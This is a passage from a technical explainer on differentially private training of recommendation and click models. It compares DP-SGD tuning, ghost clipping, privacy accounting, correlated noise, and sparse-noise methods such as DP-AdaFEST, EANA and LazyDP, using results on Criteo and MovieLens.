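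The ratio B·√T/(N·σ) shows the loss of accuracy. It divides one example's total effect on the model's weights by the noise accumulated in the same direction. For a given ε and δ, the ratio can't exceed a fixed limit, which for the Criteo data is about 0.11 at ε = 0.5 and 0.57 at ε = 3. The table shows roughly how close each run came to the limit, calculated from the published settings. The first three rows use C = 30. The last row is the final recipe, for which Denison and colleagues also tuned C and the microbatch size, a setting discussed below.

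| Batch size and passes | Steps | Share of limit, ε = 0.5 | AUC, ε = 0.5 | Share of limit, ε = 3 | AUC, ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 and 8 | 250,000 | 24% | 0.500 | 6% | 0.697 |
| 8,192 and 32 | 125,000 | 79% | 0.769 | 26% | 0.778 |
| 16,384 and 64 | 125,000 | 93% | 0.774 | 45% | 0.781 |
| 65,536 and 150 | 73,000 | 99% | 0.774 | 82% | 0.789 |

At ε = 0.5, the run with batches of 16,384 is already close to the limit, and the final recipe adds almost nothing to the AUC even though it uses much more compute. At ε = 3, the final recipe raises the AUC by another 0.008.

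Whether larger batches keep reducing the noise depends on what else stays fixed. The noise in each coordinate of the average gradient is σC/B. With a fixed number of steps T, σ eventually grows in proportion to B, so σC/B levels off at a value proportional to

C · √T / (N · ε).

The middle rows of the table have the same number of steps, and there the larger batch still helps because σ is only between about 0.6 and 1.9. With a fixed number of passes E, the number of steps is T = E·N/B, and the same expression becomes

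C · √(E / (N · B)) / ε,

which keeps falling as B grows. Denison and colleagues found it still falling at batches of more than a million. But five passes with batches of a million give only about 160 steps, which is too few to fit the model well. Larger batches therefore need more passes, and the lower noise in each step allows a larger C or a higher learning rate.

Li and colleagues saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned the language model GPT-2. Larger batches almost always helped when the number of steps was fixed, while the best results for a fixed number of passes over the data required both large batches and a high learning rate. There is less evidence for rankers, but in *SecEmb* (2025), batches of 500 gave a better trade-off between privacy and accuracy than batches of 100 on MovieLens-1M.

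Better settings improve accuracy partly by weakening privacy in practice. When one example's total influence on the model is larger relative to the noise, an attacker who sees only the finished model also benefits, so two runs with the same ε can leak different amounts. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) found that in language models, larger batches, more steps and higher learning rates were all associated with more measured leakage at a fixed ε. The formal guarantee still holds, but a well-tuned run has a smaller safety margin beyond it.

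### Microbatches

Microbatching splits each batch into small groups and clips each group's average gradient instead of each example's gradient. Early implementations used it to save memory. Denison and colleagues found that small groups also improved the click model's AUC, even though they require more noise.

Averaging gradients before clipping helps because they can cancel first. In the earlier example with gradients of 4, 4 and −8, clipping moved the parameter away from the optimum. Averaging the three gradients first gives zero, so the parameter stays at the optimum. When gradients point in unrelated directions, the average of eight is about a third as long as a single gradient, so clipping removes less of it.

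However, one example can now change the clipped gradient of its whole group. Groups of eight leave an eighth as many clipped gradients to average, so the noise in the average is eight times as strong. Multiplying C by eight would increase the noise by the same factor, but the two changes gave different AUCs, and tuning both together worked best. As with C, the largest useful group size increased with ε.

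Denison and colleagues raise the noise by a factor equal to the group size. A strict proof may need twice that much noise, because one extreme example can reverse the direction of its group's average and so change the clipped gradient by up to 2C. They don't mention this factor of two, and if their noise did not include it, the true ε is higher than reported wherever the best group size was above one.

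### Clipping without storing the gradients

DP-SGD needs the length of every example's gradient. The click model has about 78 million parameters, so one gradient takes up 312 MB at four bytes per parameter. Storing a separate gradient for each example takes 10 GB for a batch of 32. A batch of 64 takes 20 GB, more than the 16 GB on a typical Tesla P100, the graphics card used in these experiments.

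Ghost clipping avoids storing these gradients by using Ian Goodfellow's observation about linear layers, which multiply an input vector a by a matrix of weights. If g is the gradient of an example's loss with respect to the layer's output, the gradient for the weights is the matrix g·aᵀ, and its length is ‖g‖·‖a‖. For example, if a = (3, 4) and g = (1, 2, 2), the matrix has six entries and its length is 3 × 5 = 15. Backpropagation already computes both vectors, so the length can be calculated without forming the matrix.

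An embedding lookup is a linear layer whose input is a single 1 among zeros. That input has length 1, so the gradient's length is just ‖g‖. (If a history contains the same film twice, the two gradients for that row have to be added first.) The full procedure is:

1. Run backpropagation once and compute the length of each example's gradient in every layer.
2. Combine the lengths of the layers as √(length₁² + length₂² + …), which gives the total length ‖gᵢ‖.
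3. Compute the weight cᵢ = min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) for each example.
4. Run backpropagation again on the weighted loss Σᵢ cᵢ·Lᵢ, where Lᵢ is the loss on example i. The result is exactly the sum of the clipped gradients.

Li and colleagues extended the method to transformers, although a table that serves as both input and output layer needs a further change. Denison and colleagues measured its speed for the click model on one graphics card, in steps per second:

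| Batch size | No privacy | DP-SGD, storing gradients | DP-SGD, ghost clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 62.7 | 7.5 | 28.6 |
| 64 | 63.9 | out of memory | 28.1 |
| 1,024 | 14.2 | out of memory | 14.1 |
| 16,384 | 3.1 | out of memory | 3.3 |
| 65,536 | 2.9 | out of memory | 2.6 |
| 524,288 | 1.0 | out of memory | 0.8 |

Ghost clipping halves the speed of training with small batches but slows large ones only slightly. Large batches also use the hardware far better. Private training processes about 172,000 examples per second at a batch size of 65,536, compared with 14,000 at 1,024. At these speeds, 150 passes would take about eight hours with the final recipe but almost four days with batches of 1,024.

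Ghost clipping doesn't reduce the overhead of adding noise. *LazyDP* (2024) points out that adding noise forces DP-SGD to update the entire embedding table at every step. These updates are manageable with 78 million parameters but become a bottleneck for much larger tables.

### Tighter accounting

Better privacy accounting lets a run use less noise for the same ε without any other change. For years, most people used Rényi accounting, a descendant of the moments accountant. It uses a set of moments to summarize how much each step can reveal, adds these up over the steps, and converts the total to ε with a formula that loses some precision.

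Privacy loss distribution (PLD) accounting instead keeps the full distribution of the privacy loss, which is the logarithm of how much more likely an output is with a record than without it. The losses add up over many steps, and the distribution of a sum of independent losses is the convolution of their distributions, which a computer can calculate quickly and almost exactly. For a long run with the Criteo value of δ and an exact ε of 0.5, the simplest Rényi formula would give an ε of about 0.63, and an improved one about 0.53. Certifying ε = 0.5 with the simplest formula would require about 25% more noise. Denison and colleagues got a higher AUC with PLD accounting at every privacy budget, with the largest gain at small ε.

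These calculations assume Poisson sampling, which includes each example in a batch independently at random. Much software shuffles the data instead, which can reveal more. In a fixed-size batch, a hidden record takes another example's place, which can help an attacker who knows all the other gradients work out which batch contained the record. In *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), the Criteo click model had about the same AUC with shuffled and Poisson batches when the noise was equal. But with correct accounting, shuffling needs more noise at small ε, which lowered the AUC. The paper also shows how to draw Poisson batches from datasets too large for memory.

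Poisson sampling can require more noise than a scheme in which every example takes part equally often. If examples take part eight times on average under Poisson sampling, almost 1% of them take part 16 times or more, and the noise has to cover them too. *Less Random, More Private* (Dong and Özgür, 2026) instead assigns every example to the same number of randomly chosen steps. Over more than 60 realistic configurations, this reduced the required σ by up to 9.6%, with gains where σ was small and none where it was large. *Balls-and-Bins Sampling for DP-SGD* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that puts each example into one random batch per pass and is almost as simple as shuffling.

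### Noise that cancels across steps

DP-SGD draws new, independent noise at every step. But with a constant learning rate, the final model depends on the sum of all the noisy gradients, so later noise can cancel part of the earlier noise. Suppose zₜ is the independent noise for step t, and training adds

zₜ − 0.9·zₜ₋₁

instead of zₜ. Over many steps, nine tenths of each draw disappears from the sum. An attacker who sees every step could exploit the pattern, so each draw has to be larger. If each example takes part only once and there is no random sampling, it has to be 1/√(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 2.3 times as large. The accumulated noise still falls to about 0.1 × 2.3 = 23% of its previous level.

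Matrix mechanisms generalize this idea. They add the noise C⁻¹z, where z contains the independent draws for all the steps and C is here a matrix, not the clipping norm. If C is the identity matrix, the result is ordinary DP-SGD. DP-FTRL, an early matrix mechanism, arranges the noise in a tree and doesn't need random sampling. *Revisiting Privacy Amplification by Subsampling in Selective Release DPSGD* (2026) notes that this suits training on phones, which take part at unpredictable times. The best C depends on the learning-rate schedule, which *Learning Rate Scheduling with Matrix Factorization for Private Training* (2025) takes into account. If the learning rate falls during training, later noise has less effect on the model and cancels less of the earlier noise.

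Correlated noise partly conflicts with random sampling, because the privacy gain from sampling is hardest to prove when steps share noise. Banded matrices, which correlate only nearby steps, allow both. *Scaling up the Banded Matrix Factorization Mechanism for Differentially Private ML* (McKenna, 2025) reports that correlated noise works well when ε is large and there are few passes. This fits the Criteo calculation, where the final recipe reaches 99% of the ratio's limit at ε = 0.5, leaving almost nothing to gain, but only about 20% at ε = 50. Correlation can't lift the ratio above that limit, because the noise has to hide each example's total contribution however it is arranged.

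McKenna and Ganesh (2026), in *Better Batches, Better Privacy*, combined banded noise with a fixed number of steps per example. This typically reduced the error in the running sum of gradients by a factor of 1.54 (1.85 at best) compared with an earlier banded method, but by a factor of only 1.10 compared with the best earlier method. A smaller error in these sums doesn't necessarily improve a model's predictions by a similar amount.

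Memory is the main obstacle to using correlated noise in recommenders. If each step's noise depends on the previous 15 steps, the computer has to store 15 noise vectors, each as large as the model, so a 4 GB model needs 60 GB for past noise. In *Cocoon*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained click models on Criteo data with correlated noise. When the past noise didn't fit on the graphics card, training with 15 stored vectors took 6 to 14 times as long as with DP-SGD.

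Their system, Cocoon, computes the noise for rarely used rows before training starts. It adds a row's accumulated noise all at once, just before an example uses the row or training ends. This made training 2.3 to 10.8 times faster than the standard ways of handling the history, but the privacy guarantee holds only if attackers see just the finished model, not the intermediate updates. Kim and colleagues measured speed and memory but not accuracy, so their results don't show whether correlated noise improves a private click model. *DP-λCGD* (2026) avoids the storage problem by correlating each step's noise only with the previous step's, as in the example above. It needs about as much memory as DP-SGD and was competitive with methods that use a much longer history.

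### The privacy cost of tuning

Every training run on private data reveals something about that data, even if nobody publishes the model. One unusual record might make a learning rate of 0.1 look better than 0.01, and the published choice would then depend on that record. Denison and colleagues acknowledge that tuning should also satisfy differential privacy, but like most earlier work, they leave the privacy loss from tuning out of their accounting. *DC-SGD* (2025) also describes this omission as the usual practice.

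For the final click results, Denison and colleagues considered four clipping norms and three microbatch sizes at each ε, or 12 combinations. If each run satisfies ε = 0.5, tight accounting for all 12 gives a total ε of about 1.9. Keeping the total at 0.5 would limit each run to about 0.13. Neither figure includes the earlier experiments with optimizers and batch sizes.

Private selection uses much less of the privacy budget because it publishes only the best model. One such method draws the number of runs at random and picks random settings for each. *Private and Stable Test-Time Adaptation with Differential Privacy* (2026) reports that such methods can have a total privacy loss as low as two to three times that of a single run. For a total budget of ε = 3, each run would have to use an ε between 1 and 1.5.

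As a rough estimate from the published losses, at a total of ε = 3 this would increase the rise in AUC loss from 8.8% to between 12% and 14%, and lower the AUC from 0.789 to about 0.78. At a total of ε = 30, each run could still use an ε of 10 to 15, and the AUC would fall by only about 0.001. Accounting for tuning therefore affects accuracy most at the strict budgets that offer meaningful formal protection.

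Random search is also inefficient, because it doesn't use the results of earlier runs to choose the next settings. *Differentially Private Hyperparameter Tuning using Local Bayesian Optimization* (Sopa, 2025) uses noisy validation scores to choose each adjustment to the settings. This method did better than random search when there were many settings to tune.

Another option is to tune less. *Towards hyperparameter-free optimization with differential privacy* (2025) adjusts the learning rate automatically during a single run, using about 1% of the privacy budget to measure the loss and the rest for the gradients. Tuning on public data uses none of the privacy budget, as long as it doesn't involve the private records. A company could choose its batch size, optimizer and clipping norm on the public Criteo data and then train once on its own. Those settings may not be the best for its data,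 but the ε it reports would cover everything it did with private records.

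## Adding noise to fewer embedding rows

DP-SGD adds noise to every row of every embedding table at every step. Several algorithms add noise to far fewer rows, or add it later. They can make training more than a hundred times faster, but they rarely make the model more accurate at the same ε.

### Why untouched rows need noise

Skipped rows can expose someone in the finished model, as in the earlier example of a book with a single buyer. An attacker who watches training can learn even more. Suppose a training step uses data from only two people, Ann and Ben, and adds noise only to the rows of films they have watched.

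| Film | Ann watched it | Ben watched it | Row after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | changed |
| B | yes | yes | changed |
| C | no | yes | changed |
| D | no | no | unchanged |

Ben knows his own history and sees the table before and after the step. Row A changed although he never watched film A, so Ann must have watched it. Row D did not change, so she has not watched film D. Stronger noise would not help, because it alters the numbers in the changed rows but not which rows changed. Larger batches don't solve the problem either, because an attacker may know everyone's data except the target's.

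DP-SGD prevents this leak by changing all four rows. A sparser algorithm must either choose rows in a way that barely depends on any one person or keep the table secret until every row has received its noise.

### DP-FEST: choosing frequent rows before training

The simpler of two algorithms by Ghazi and colleagues, DP-FEST (filtering-enabled sparse training), selects the most frequent category values and then runs DP-SGD on their rows and the ordinary layers only. All other rows keep their starting values. If public data shows which values are frequent, the selection uses none of the privacy budget. Otherwise, DP-FEST selects the values privately:

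1. Count the training examples that contain each value j. Call this count hⱼ.
2. Add independent random noise to every count: ĥⱼ = hⱼ + Gumbel(1/ε′). The Gumbel distribution is a bell curve with a longer tail on the right, and 1/ε′ sets its width.
3. Keep the values with the largest noisy counts.

One example can change one count per feature by at most 1. Ghazi and colleagues use ε = 0.01 for selection and split it equally among the 26 categorical features in the Criteo data, so each feature gets ε′ = 0.01/26. With a total budget of ε = 1, this leaves 0.99 for training.

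Such a small budget makes the selection imprecise. The noise added to each count has a scale of 26/0.01 = 2,600. In the largest table, which has 82,741 values, it would raise the counts of about a thousand values by more than 11,000. With 45 million examples, very common values still have counts large enough to stand out from the noise, but the choice between values that appear at most a few hundred times is close to random.

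### DP-AdaFEST: choosing rows in every batch

A fixed list of rows cannot adjust to changes in the data, such as new products. DP-AdaFEST, the adaptive version, selects rows again at every step. It has two clipping norms C₁ and C₂, two noise multipliers σ₁ and σ₂, and a threshold τ.

1. For each example i, compute the gradient gᵢ and a list vᵢ with one entry per embedding row. The entry is 1 if the example gives that row a nonzero gradient, and 0 otherwise.
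2. Clip each list to length C₁, add up the lists, and add noise: V = Σᵢ clip(vᵢ, C₁) + N(0, σ₁²C₁²I).
3. Keep row j if V[j] ≥ τ. In every example's gradient, set the parts for all other rows to zero.
4. Clip what is left of each gradient to length C₂ and add up the results. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ₂C₂ to the kept rows and the ordinary layers.
5. Update the model with this noisy sum.

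The pattern of changed rows now reveals only which entries of V reached the threshold, and V is already private. A row can change even if no example in the batch uses it, and a row that Ann used can stay unchanged. This protects her even from an attacker who sees every update.

For example, suppose that each example mentions one row, with C₁ = 1, σ₁ = 5 and τ = 20:

| Examples in the batch that mention the row | Chance that the row passes |
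|---|---|
| 0 | 0.003% |
| 10 | 2.3% |
| 20 | 50% |
| 30 | 97.7% |

Of a million unmentioned rows, about 32 would pass by chance and receive pure noise, whereas DP-SGD would add noise to all of them. In the click model, each example mentions 26 rows, so its list has Euclidean length √26 ≈ 5.1. Clipping to C₁ = 1 shrinks every entry to about 0.2, so a row needs about five times as many mentions to pass as it would without clipping.

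Drawing noise for a million counts would use up some of the time saved. Every unmentioned row has the same small probability of passing, so Ghazi and colleagues instead draw the sizes of the gaps between the ones that pass. The average gap in this example is about 31,600 rows, so about 32 draws replace a million.

### Splitting the budget between counts and gradients

DP-AdaFEST releases two noisy results per step, the counts and the gradient. Together they cost as much privacy as one DP-SGD step with noise multiplier

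σ = 1 / √(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²).

Ordinary privacy accounting gives the σ needed for a target ε, and the ratio σ₁/σ₂ then determines how much of the privacy budget each release uses.

| σ₁/σ₂ | Noise multiplier for the counts, σ₁ | Noise multiplier for the gradient, σ₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41σ | 1.41σ |
| 5 | 5.10σ | 1.02σ |
| 10 | 10.05σ | 1.005σ |

Ratios of 5 and 10 gave the best accuracy. At a ratio of 5, the gradient needs only 2% more noise per coordinate than with DP-SGD. The counts can be noisier because they only determine which rows pass. But with noisier counts, more unmentioned rows pass, which makes the gradient less sparse.

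### Gradient size and accuracy on Criteo

Ghazi and colleagues trained click models on about 45 million Criteo examples in batches of 2,048. DP-AdaFEST reduced the number of nonzero values in the embedding gradient by a factor of more than 500,000 compared with DP-SGD, while lowering AUC by less than 0.005. Huang and Zhang (2023) give the privacy budget for this comparison as ε = 1 in *Sparsity-preserving differentially private training*. Running DP-AdaFEST on rows preselected by DP-FEST increased the reduction factor to more than a million. The earlier selection algorithm by Zhang, Mironov and Hejazinia lost too much accuracy in every configuration.

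A reduction this large means the embedding tables hardly train. The published vocabulary sizes and vector lengths imply that the 26 tables contain about 9.6 million numbers. A 500,000-fold reduction leaves about 19 of them updated per step, fewer than in a single row of the largest table. The paper elsewhere gives a vocabulary about five times as large, but even then only a few rows would change per step. A batch of 2,048 examples probably uses thousands of different rows, so DP-AdaFEST must be discarding nearly all of the real embedding gradient along with the noise.

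The small drop in AUC suggests that the tables learn little under DP-SGD with these settings. The model can still use the numeric features, and its ordinary layers can learn to recognize the random starting vectors of common values. Similarly, when Ghazi and colleagues fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa at ε = 1, freezing its word vectors lowered accuracy by only about 0.4 percentage points on two tasks, although those vectors were pretrained rather than random.

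An AUC loss of 0.005 is also larger than it sounds. In experiments by Denison and colleagues, doubling ε from 0.5 to 1 raised the click model's AUC by the same amount.

Ghazi and colleagues also used the full Criteo dataset, which has over four billion examples from 24 days. They trained on the first 18 days, updating the model as data arrived, and tested on the last six. With daily updates, DP-SGD reached an AUC of 0.7313 at ε = 1 and 0.7345 at ε = 8, compared with 0.7846 without privacy. An AUC loss of 0.005 would therefore outweigh the gain from raising ε from 1 to 8. At equal AUC, DP-AdaFEST reduced the gradient size more than twice as much as DP-FEST did. DP-FEST worked much better when it updated its frequency counts during training than when it used only the first day's counts.

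Smaller gradients speed up training, but not in proportion to the reduction in size. In a test of a single embedding layer with a million rows, 100 steps took 6.6 seconds with DP-SGD and 0.32 seconds with DP-AdaFEST, so DP-AdaFEST was about 21 times faster. With ten million rows, it was 177 times faster. A full model would gain less, because its other layers also take time.

### Rows that never pass the threshold

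A row that never passes keeps its random starting value. For an item that appears three times in a million examples, this loses little, because DP-SGD would fill the row almost entirely with noise. Freezing such rows could help a ranker, since noise can't move them towards a user's vector by chance.

Items with a moderate number of mentions can lose more accuracy. For an item with 300 mentions in a million examples, the earlier rule of thumb gives a signal-to-noise ratio between about 1 and 10 under DP-SGD at ε = 1, because the signal builds up over thousands of steps. But a batch of 1,000 examples contains only 0.3 mentions of the item on average. With the settings in the example above, its row would pass the threshold about once in 20,000 steps, often in a batch that doesn't mention the item. DP-AdaFEST therefore learns almost nothing about this item, while DP-SGD could learn about it.

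A lower threshold would let through more of these rows, but also more unmentioned ones. Larger batches contain more mentions, but they also need a larger σ for the same ε. Ghazi and colleagues found that raising τ from a small value hardly affected accuracy, while a very high τ, such as 500 for batches of 1,024, could reduce it sharply. They report only overall accuracy, which can hide losses on rare values.

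DP-AdaFEST also doesn't suit rankers whose loss scores the whole catalogue, because the counts then can't distinguish between items.

### When sparser noise improves accuracy

Leaving out rows reduces the variance from noise but introduces bias, because the dropped gradients are missing at every step. To compare the two effects, let D be the number of coordinates in the gradient, h the number that DP-AdaFEST keeps, and γ the share of the gradient it drops. Let L be the maximum length of the gradient, s the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate, and T the number of steps. For convex losses, Ghazi and colleagues show that DP-AdaFEST has the better error bound if

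√(L²(1 + γ)² + h·s²) + γL√T < √(L² + D·s²).

The noise term is smaller on the left because h is much smaller than D, but the left side also contains the bias γL√T. For long runs, substituting the noise required by a fixed privacy budget, with L equal to the clipping norm, simplifies the condition to roughly

γ < (√D − √h) · √(ln(1/δ)) / (N·ε).

With a million examples, a table of a million rows with 64 numbers each, and δ = 10⁻⁶, DP-AdaFEST can drop up to about 2.7% of the gradient at ε = 1 if it keeps 1% of the coordinates, but only 0.3% at ε = 8. Sparser noise therefore has the best chance of improving accuracy when the table is large, the privacy budget is strict, and the dropped rows contribute almost nothing to the gradient. This guide is rough because it compares two upper bounds and ignores clipping and the privacy budget used for counts.

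The experiments fit this pattern. DP-AdaFEST occasionally had higher accuracy than DP-SGD, but only when it reduced the gradient size very little, so the 500,000-fold reduction and the accuracy gains come from different settings.

Clipping may contribute to these gains. DP-AdaFEST drops rows before it clips the gradient, so the remaining rows may be clipped less. If a gradient is spread evenly over 26 rows and 20 of them fall below the threshold, each of the other six can keep about twice as much of its gradient. The published experiments do not measure this effect separately.

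### EANA: noise only on the rows in use

In *EANA*, Berlowitz, Chen and colleagues (2022) add noise only to embedding rows with nonzero gradients, as in the example with Ann and Ben. They acknowledge that this is not differentially private against an attacker who sees the model during training. They assume an attacker who sees only the finished model, but EANA has no general guarantee against that attacker either. Their theorem covers only a linear loss, one pass over the data, and datasets in which at least a certain number of examples use every coordinate.

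The theorem needs that minimum because a row receives noise only when an example uses it. If n examples in separate batches use an item's row, the row receives n draws of noise, with a combined standard deviation proportional to √n. Rare items, which reveal the most about individuals, therefore get the least noise. *LazyDP* adds that a row with no noise reveals that nobody in the dataset has the corresponding feature. To detect this, an attacker would need the row's starting value, which an earlier release of a regularly updated model could supply.

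Berlowitz and colleagues tested for memorization with a method known as the secret sharer attack. They planted artificial examples, or canaries, in the training data and ranked the model's loss on each canary among its losses on n similar examples that it had not seen. A canary with the m-th lowest loss has an exposure of

log₂(n) − log₂(m).

With n = 16,384, a canary ranked first has an exposure of 14, and one ranked in the middle has an exposure of 1. The test model predicted the next film in MovieLens 20M histories. The training data contained 450 different canaries, each repeated between 1 and 100 times.

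Canaries that appeared once or twice had low exposure even without noise. Those repeated 50 or 100 times had much higher exposure, which both DP-SGD and EANA greatly reduced at a noise multiplier of 0.01. EANA tended to leave somewhat more exposure than DP-SGD. At 0.001, both methods protected less, and EANA's protection weakened more. On an industrial dataset with a vocabulary of five million, EANA again reduced exposure greatly at 0.01, but only slightly at 0.001.

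These results are weak evidence that EANA is safe. The test examines the model's losses, not which rows changed, so it can miss the leak that EANA introduces. The noise was also very weak. Under the usual definition, a noise multiplier of 0.01 gives even DP-SGD an ε in the thousands.

At that noise level, EANA's recommendations were slightly more precise than DP-SGD's. This doesn't show that sparser noise improves accuracy at a given ε, because EANA's guarantee is weaker. Its clear advantage is speed, measured here in training steps per second:

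| | MovieLens 20M | Industrial data, 100,000 values | Industrial data, 5 million values |
|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 363 | 236 | 232 |
| EANA | 223 | 175 | 70 |
| DP-SGD | 78 | 37 | 1.3 |

Berlowitz and colleagues give 20 million steps as an example of a production run. At the largest vocabulary size, a run of that length would take about 178 days with DP-SGD and just over three days with EANA.

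### LazyDP: postponing the noise

LazyDP eventually adds noise to every row, but not at every step. A row's value affects training only when an example uses it, so LazyDP can delay the noise until then.

1. Load the next batch one step early and list the rows it will read.
2. For each of these rows, look up how many steps' worth of noise is missing.
3. If k steps' noise is missing, add a single Gaussian draw with variance k·σ²C², scaled by the learning rate and batch size as usual.
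4. After the last step, add the missing noise to all rows before releasing the model.

LazyDP can replace k draws with one because the sum of k independent Gaussian draws is also Gaussian, with k times the variance. Suppose training lasts eight steps and examples read a row only in steps 4 and 7. LazyDP adds the noise for steps 1 to 3 just before step 4, the noise for steps 4 to 6 just before step 7, and the noise for steps 7 and 8 at the end. It needs three draws for this row, compared with eight for DP-SGD.

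LazyDP computes every gradient from rows with the same probability distribution as in DP-SGD, so the finished model has the same distribution too. Its expected accuracy is therefore the same, and so is its ε against an attacker who sees only the finished model. But someone who watches training can see which rows receive noise and infer what the next batch contains. This makes LazyDP unsuitable for training on users' phones with an untrusted server.

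The single-draw shortcut works directly for plain SGD. If the learning rate changes, each step's variance needs a different weight. Momentum complicates the calculation because it carries noise into later updates, and one combined draw cannot reproduce Adam's rescaling of each update. Denison and colleagues train their click model with momentum, so LazyDP would need a modified calculation to match their training exactly.

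The experiments in "LazyDP" measured training time and energy use on a 96 GB recommendation model. The times below are relative to non-private training with batches of 2,048.

| Batch size | No privacy | EANA | LazyDP | DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 257.6 |
| 2,048 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 259.2 |
| 4,096 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 260.0 |

LazyDP was on average 119 times faster than DP-SGD. Most of the gain came from combining the noise draws, since postponing the noise without combining them made training only 72% faster. LazyDP was only about 17 times faster than DP-SGD when each example read 30 rows per table. It took 27% to 37% longer than EANA, a small slowdown for a real privacy guarantee if only the finished model becomes public.

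### Correlated noise and training on phones

Postponing independent noise leaves accuracy unchanged, but correlated noise can improve it at the same ε. Pillutla and Upadhyay (2025) report in *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* that companies already use such mechanisms at global scale. LazyDP's method of combining postponed draws into one fresh draw doesn't work with correlated noise, because later noise has to cancel particular earlier draws.

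Cocoon, the system by Kim and colleagues, therefore computes such noise before training. It determines when training will read each row by generating the same random batches in advance. The stored noise took up 4.3 to 31.6 times as much memory as the model. On Criteo data, handling the most frequently used 7% of rows separately cut the number of stored entries by more than half. *DP-λCGD* does not need to store noise because it regenerates the previous step's noise from a pseudorandom generator.

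In federated training, sending every phone the full embedding table is impractical, but a phone that downloads only the rows it needs reveals the user's features to the server before any noise is added. FEDORA, a system by Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), uses oblivious memory, a storage technique that hides which rows each phone reads and updates. FEDORA does not reduce the accuracy loss from DP-SGD's noise.

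### How cheaper training can improve accuracy

Faster training improves accuracy if the time saved is used for larger batches and more passes over the data. In tuning experiments, Denison and colleagues raised the click model's best AUC from 0.750 to 0.774 at ε = 0.5 by increasing the batch size from 1,024 to 65,536 and making more passes. That gain is several times the 0.005 AUC loss that Ghazi and colleagues accepted for DP-AdaFEST with batches of 2,048.

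But the speedup is smaller for large batches. DP-SGD generates the same amount of noise per step whatever the batch size, so noise takes up a smaller share of the time when each step processes more examples. LazyDP's measured speedup over DP-SGD falls from about 150 times at a batch size of 1,024 to 84 times at 4,096. Extrapolating both methods' training times linearly to a batch size of 65,536 gives a speedup of about ten times. That would still cut a month of training to three days, which could make the more accurate settings practical for very large embedding tables.

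## Spending more of the privacy budget on rare items

In MovieLens 10M, the most popular 20% of films have more than 85% of the ratings, an average of about 4,000 per film, compared with fewer than 180 for the rest. Training that treats every rating equally gives the popular films far more signal than they need. By the earlier rule of thumb, at ε = 1 and with every mention contributing the full clipping norm, halving the signal for an item with 10,000 mentions would add only about 0.2 degrees of error to the direction of its row, while doubling the signal for an item with 30 mentions would cut its error from 45 degrees to 27. Several methods therefore move part of each user's privacy budget from popular items to rare ones, without changing the user's overall guarantee.

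### How a noisy rare film harms other films

DPALS, the private version of alternating least squares, computes each user's vector from the vectors of the films that user has rated. If one of those is a rare film with an inaccurate vector, the user's predictions for all other films can be inaccurate too.

Suppose each vector is a single number, and the correct value for both a hit and an obscure film is 2. A user rated both films one star above average. Without regularization, the best user vector is (2 + 2)/(2² + 2²) = 0.5, which predicts both ratings exactly. If noise changes the obscure film's vector to 6, the user's vector becomes (2 + 6)/(2² + 6²) = 0.2. The prediction for the hit falls from 1 star above average to 0.4, even though the hit's vector is still correct. In the next round, DPALS recomputes the hit's vector from user vectors with errors like this one.

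### Learning vectors only for frequent films

The simplest remedy that Chien and colleagues use is to learn vectors only for the most frequently rated films. For any other film, DPALS predicts the user's average rating. All of a user's rare films therefore get the same prediction, but they add no noise to the user vectors.

The best share of films to train on depends on the privacy budget:

| ε | MovieLens 10M (rating prediction) | MovieLens 20M (recommendation) |
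|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 40% | 10% |
| 10 | 50% | 5% |
| 20 | 60% | 5% |

Without privacy, leaving films out of training did not help. At ε = 1 on MovieLens 10M, the best results came from keeping 5% of the films, about 530, which account for more than half of the ratings. The test scores cover the full catalogue, including errors on the films left out. On MovieLens 20M, the best private models learned vectors for only about 1,000 to 2,000 of the 20,108 films. A model can therefore achieve a good Recall@20 on this dataset even if it leaves out at least 90% of the catalogue.

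### Keeping each user's rarest ratings

DPALS also caps the number of ratings it uses from each person. Choosing which ratings to keep at random makes the skew worse, because people with few ratings mostly rate popular films. (Chien and colleagues measured a correlation of −0.243 between the number of ratings a user gave and the number a film received.) A cap removes ratings only from heavy users, who supply most of the ratings of rare films. Chien and colleagues instead keep each user's k rarest films, as follows:

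1. Draw up to k ratings at random from each user.
2. Count the ratings of each film in this sample, and add Gaussian noise to every count.
3. Keep the films with the highest noisy counts.
4. Return to each user's full history and, among the films kept in step 3, select the k with the lowest noisy counts.
5. Count the selected ratings again, with fresh noise, for later use in regularization.

One user can change at most k counts by 1 each, so the list of counts changes by at most √k in L2 norm, or about 7 for k = 50. On MovieLens 10M, the noise added to each count had a standard deviation of 100 at ε = 1 and 10 at ε = 10. Under Rényi accounting, these settings imply that counting used about a quarter of the total privacy budget at ε = 1 and a third at ε = 10.

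Without step 3, users would fill their limited places in step 4 with films that have only three or four ratings, which DPALS can't learn anyway.

At ε = 10 on MovieLens 10M, keeping the rarest ratings lowered the rating error (RMSE) from 0.870 to 0.854. *Private Learning with Public Features* (2023) calls a 0.004 improvement on this benchmark significant, so 0.016 is a large gain for a change in sampling. The choice of ratings made little difference to models trained without noise, which suggests that rare ratings help mainly by strengthening weak signals. Once DPALS kept the rarest ratings, restricting training to frequent films made only a marginal further difference at ε = 10, but it mattered much more at smaller ε and on MovieLens 20M.

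### Dividing a user's influence by weights

A cap either keeps a rating at full strength or discards it. Krichene, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Task Differential Privacy Under Distribution Skew*, replace this choice with weights. Let ωᵢⱼ be the weight of user i's rating of item j. For every user i, the weights must satisfy

Σⱼ ωᵢⱼ² ≤ β,

where the sum runs over the items the user has rated. The weights are squared because each item has its own row, so a user's contributions to different rows combine like the sides of a right triangle. The total β plays the role of the privacy budget. With the noise level that Krichene and colleagues fix in advance, β ≤ ε²/(8·ln(1/δ)) is enough for (ε, δ)-differential privacy when ε is at most ln(1/δ).

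In DP-SGD, the weights enter each step as follows:

1. For every rating, compute the gradient for the item's row and clip it to length C.
2. Multiply it by ωᵢⱼ.
3. Add up the weighted gradients for each item, and add equally strong noise to every row.

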